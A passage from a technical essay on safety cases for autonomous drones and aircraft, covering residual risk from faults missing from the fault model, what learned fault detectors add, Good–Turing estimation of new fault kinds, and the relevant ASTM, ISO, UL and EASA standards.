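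Estimating the rate of unlisted faults raises the same problem as estimating assumption coverage. Flying 300,000 hours without a dangerous unlisted fault would support the drone's figure of $10^{-5}$, but someone must still argue that future flights will resemble those already flown.

The miss rate needs a similar argument. A detector that catches all 20 fault classes in a well-designed test could still miss up to 14% of classes, and even that bound holds only if the 20 are a random sample. If it also misses 14% of individual faults, the risk from unlisted faults is $1.8 \times 10^{-6}$ per hour. This detector and fallback would meet civil aviation's target of $10^{-9}$ per hour only if unlisted faults occurred fewer than about five times in a billion hours. A detector can therefore reduce the risk considerably, but meeting the target would still depend mostly on the design and the fault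 model.

### The dispute over unproved detectors

Part of the case against relying on a learned detector follows from the sum. If engineers may use only what they can prove, they have to assume that the detector misses every unlisted fault ($m = 1$), because the impossibility results rule out a general limit on misses. The fallback's quality then no longer matters, and the risk from unlisted faults stays at $10^{-5}$. False alarms still add $10^{-6}$, so under this assumption the detector makes the drone's risk limit worse.

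The standards organisation ASTM takes a similar approach to aircraft. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) sets requirements for runtime assurance and defines the system's coverage as

$$D_{RTA} = D_{RF} \cap D_M,$$

where $D_{RF}$ contains the operating points at which a recovery function (ASTM's term for a fallback) can keep the aircraft safe or restore what the unproven primary function provided, and $D_M$ contains those at which a monitor can detect misbehaviour. Engineers may include a point only if they can assure this at design time, and they may use the system only within its coverage. They could install a learned detector next to an assured monitor, but under this definition it would add no coverage without such assurance.

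Engineers may also analyse less if they have a detector. Suppose a known fault occurs once in 100,000 hours, and a verified protection would fail to handle it once in 10,000 times. With the protection, the fault adds a risk of $10^{-9}$ per hour. If the engineers leave it to the detector instead, it adds $2.4 \times 10^{-6}$ per hour, or 2,400 times as much. If they left enough faults to the detector for the rate of unlisted faults to almost quadruple, the drone would be no safer than it was without a detector. ASTM advises designers not to use runtime assurance to make up for poor design of the function it monitors.

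The case for the detector is that the proof doesn't cover unlisted faults, so without a detector their full rate remains in the sum. Catching any of them lowers the total risk as long as false alarms don't add more risk than the detector removes. In the drone example, this holds if the detector misses fewer than about 89% of unlisted faults. Engineers may be unable to show that a detector misses only 20%, but it is much easier to argue that it misses fewer than 89%.

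They also don't need the exact miss rate to estimate the benefit. The sum is linear in $m$, so the expected risk depends only on the average of the plausible miss rates, provided the other inputs don't vary with $m$. An engineer who considers 10% and 90% equally likely can use 50%, which gives an estimated total of $6.35 \times 10^{-6}$ per hour, a little under two-thirds of the total without a detector. The actual risk could be higher than this estimate.

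There is therefore a strong argument for installing the detector when false alarms do little harm, but claiming a guaranteed benefit is always hard to justify. A cautious safety case would count the harm from false alarms in full, assume no benefit from the detector when setting any guaranteed limit, and require the same fault analysis as it would without the detector. It could report the expected benefit separately, with the reasons for believing it.

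### From an alarm to a new entry in the fault model

A detector can also improve the proof over time:

1. Investigators find out whether an alarm was real and, if so, what caused it.
2. Engineers add the fault to the fault model, preferably in a form that also covers its close variants.
3. They run the verification again.
4. If it fails, they change the design until it succeeds.

Suppose an alarm reveals that icing can block both of a drone's altitude sensors at once. Listing icing as a common cause of failure doesn't make the drone any safer. The risk falls only when engineers add something like a heater or a sensor that ice doesn't affect.

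Topcu and colleagues recommend continually adapting a safety argument in this way as its context changes, and making the adaptations visible to everyone affected. A redesign can alter normal behaviour too, so engineers may need to record new runs and recalibrate the detector. When investigators conclude that an alarm was false, they can add the run to the normal recordings to reduce future false alarms. But if they are wrong, the detector learns to treat a fault as normal.

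Alarms also lead investigators only to faults that the detector can catch. In the example, it catches unlisted faults at a rate of $8 \times 10^{-6}$ per hour and misses others at $2 \times 10^{-6}$. If each kind of fault is either always caught or always missed, and engineers eventually list and eliminate every kind the detector catches, the risk from unlisted faults falls only from $2.4 \times 10^{-6}$ to $2 \times 10^{-6}$. The detector would then miss every unlisted fault that remained, although its measured record would look excellent throughout.

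Engineers therefore need other ways to discover faults, such as accident reports, maintenance inspections and close study of randomly chosen flights without an alarm. These also provide some evidence about the miss rate. If engineers have found 30 new kinds of fault in a fleet, and the detector raised no alarm when six of them first appeared, it missed 20% of those 30. The true share is higher if there were other new kinds that nobody noticed.

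### Estimating what remains

The record of discoveries can also show roughly how often new kinds of fault will appear. The method is called Good–Turing estimation, after Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who published it in 1953. Suppose investigators have confirmed $N$ faults, and $n_1$ kinds of fault have appeared exactly once and were not in the original fault model. The probability that the next fault is of a new kind is then about

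$$\frac{n_1}{N}.$$

We can estimate the chance that the next fault will be of a new kind by treating each recorded fault in turn as if it were the next one. It would count as new only if its kind was missing from the original fault model and appeared just once in the record. If 12 of 200 recorded faults meet both conditions, the next fault has about a 6% chance of being new.

If the fleet flew 200,000 hours to produce this record, new kinds should appear at a rate of about

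$$\frac{n_1}{T} = \frac{12}{200{,}000} = 6 \times 10^{-5}$$

per hour, where $T$ is the number of hours. If one in six would cause an accident without intervention, this gives the $10^{-5}$ used for $\lambda_U$ above. The estimate is useful because it turns a vague worry about unknown faults into a number based on experience. But it assumes that the recorded faults and the next one are independent draws from the same unchanging mix, and this often fails.

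If neither the detector nor anyone else notices a kind of fault, it never enters the record. The estimate therefore covers only faults that investigators can find, and it would be too low for the others even after millions of hours.

**Shared causes.** The two MK30 drones that cut their motors within four minutes of each other would count as one kind of fault seen twice, so they would not add to $n_1$. But the two crashes had a common cause and provide little more evidence than one. If every new software defect appeared in two drones on the same day, $n_1$ would be zero, and the estimate would predict no new faults even though new defects kept arriving.

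Investigators who record every altimeter problem as "sensor fault" will find fewer kinds of fault that appear only once than investigators who distinguish ice, dust and software defects. For a safety proof, two faults should count as the same kind only if the same entry in the fault model covers both.

**Repairs.** If engineers eliminate each fault after its first appearance, no kind can appear twice, so every new kind stays in $n_1$ and the estimate is too high. The dates of discovery are then more informative. If ten new kinds appeared in the first 100,000 hours and two in the next 100,000, the rate has probably fallen well below the average of $6 \times 10^{-5}$ per hour.

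**Updates.** New software, new hardware or a new climate can introduce faults that were impossible when investigators compiled the record.

Good–Turing estimation measures how often new kinds of fault will appear but not how much harm they will do, and one kind that brings down a whole fleet may matter more than a hundred that each delay a delivery.

### Standards for road vehicles and autonomous products

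The car industry divides unlisted faults between two standards. ISO 26262 covers faults in electrical and electronic systems, such as a broken sensor or a software defect. ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) covers hazards that arise without any such fault, because the specification or the technology's performance is inadequate. For example, a car may fail to handle an uncommon road sign because its specification omits the sign. ISO notes that such an insufficiency can be known or unknown at a given point in the system's life.

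The standard treats known and unknown scenarios in separate chapters and requires developers to evaluate the remaining risk from each. They also need an acceptance criterion, which defines a tolerable level of risk, and a validation target, which is the evidence that the system meets it. ISO's examples include a criterion based on traffic statistics and a target of no hazardous behaviour during an endurance run of a given length.

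The 2022 edition added a chapter on what happens after a product reaches its users, including topics to observe and a process for resolving problems. A detector's alarms can support this feedback from operation to analysis. This is still the published edition, but a revision is under way and entered its working-draft stage on 3 July 2026 (ISO, 2026). In December 2024, ISO also published ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles that covers unsafe vehicle behaviour caused by inadequate outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors in AI components.

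UL 4600 applies more widely, to products that operate without human supervision. Its third edition, from March 2023, added autonomous trucks. UL describes the standard's approach as claim-based, with a list of topics that every safety case must address. A developer could therefore include a residual-risk sum in the case, but would have to defend the numbers that can be supported only by argument.

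### Standards and proposed rules for aircraft

ASTM still lists its 2021 practice for runtime assurance, F3269-21, as active. It requires designers to develop the monitor, the switch and the recovery function to the level of assurance set by a safety assessment. Designers must also account for every delay between the sensor's input and the end of the recovery, and ensure that the system detects and handles failures of the protective components themselves.

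ASTM recommends, but does not require, that designers write an acceptable false alarm rate into the system's specification. It makes no similar allowance for misses, since the monitor must detect any behaviour that indicates the aircraft will leave its safe state. That requirement applies whether or not the cause of the behaviour has been listed, but designers can meet it only where they can show that the monitor works.

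European aviation rules for AI are still in preparation. On 10 November 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in NPA 2025-07. According to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026), the proposal covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them. Public comments closed in March 2026, and as of September the agency had not published its responses. It plans a second proposal to apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

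EASA suggests that authorities ask whether a developer's evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions, and how the operator will detect and manage unexpected behaviour after deployment. According to Torens and Gupta (2025) of the German Aerospace Center, certification guidance also calls for monitoring the environment during operation and checking that it matches the training data. Out-of-distribution detection could help with that check.

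EASA's "advanced automation" category includes aircraft that fly with little or no human intervention. The agency began to address this category on 3 June 2026 in Proposed Issue 03 of its AI concept paper, a draft of its technical guidance. The draft also adds reinforcement learning to the techniques covered, and was open for comment until 12 August (EASA, 2026).
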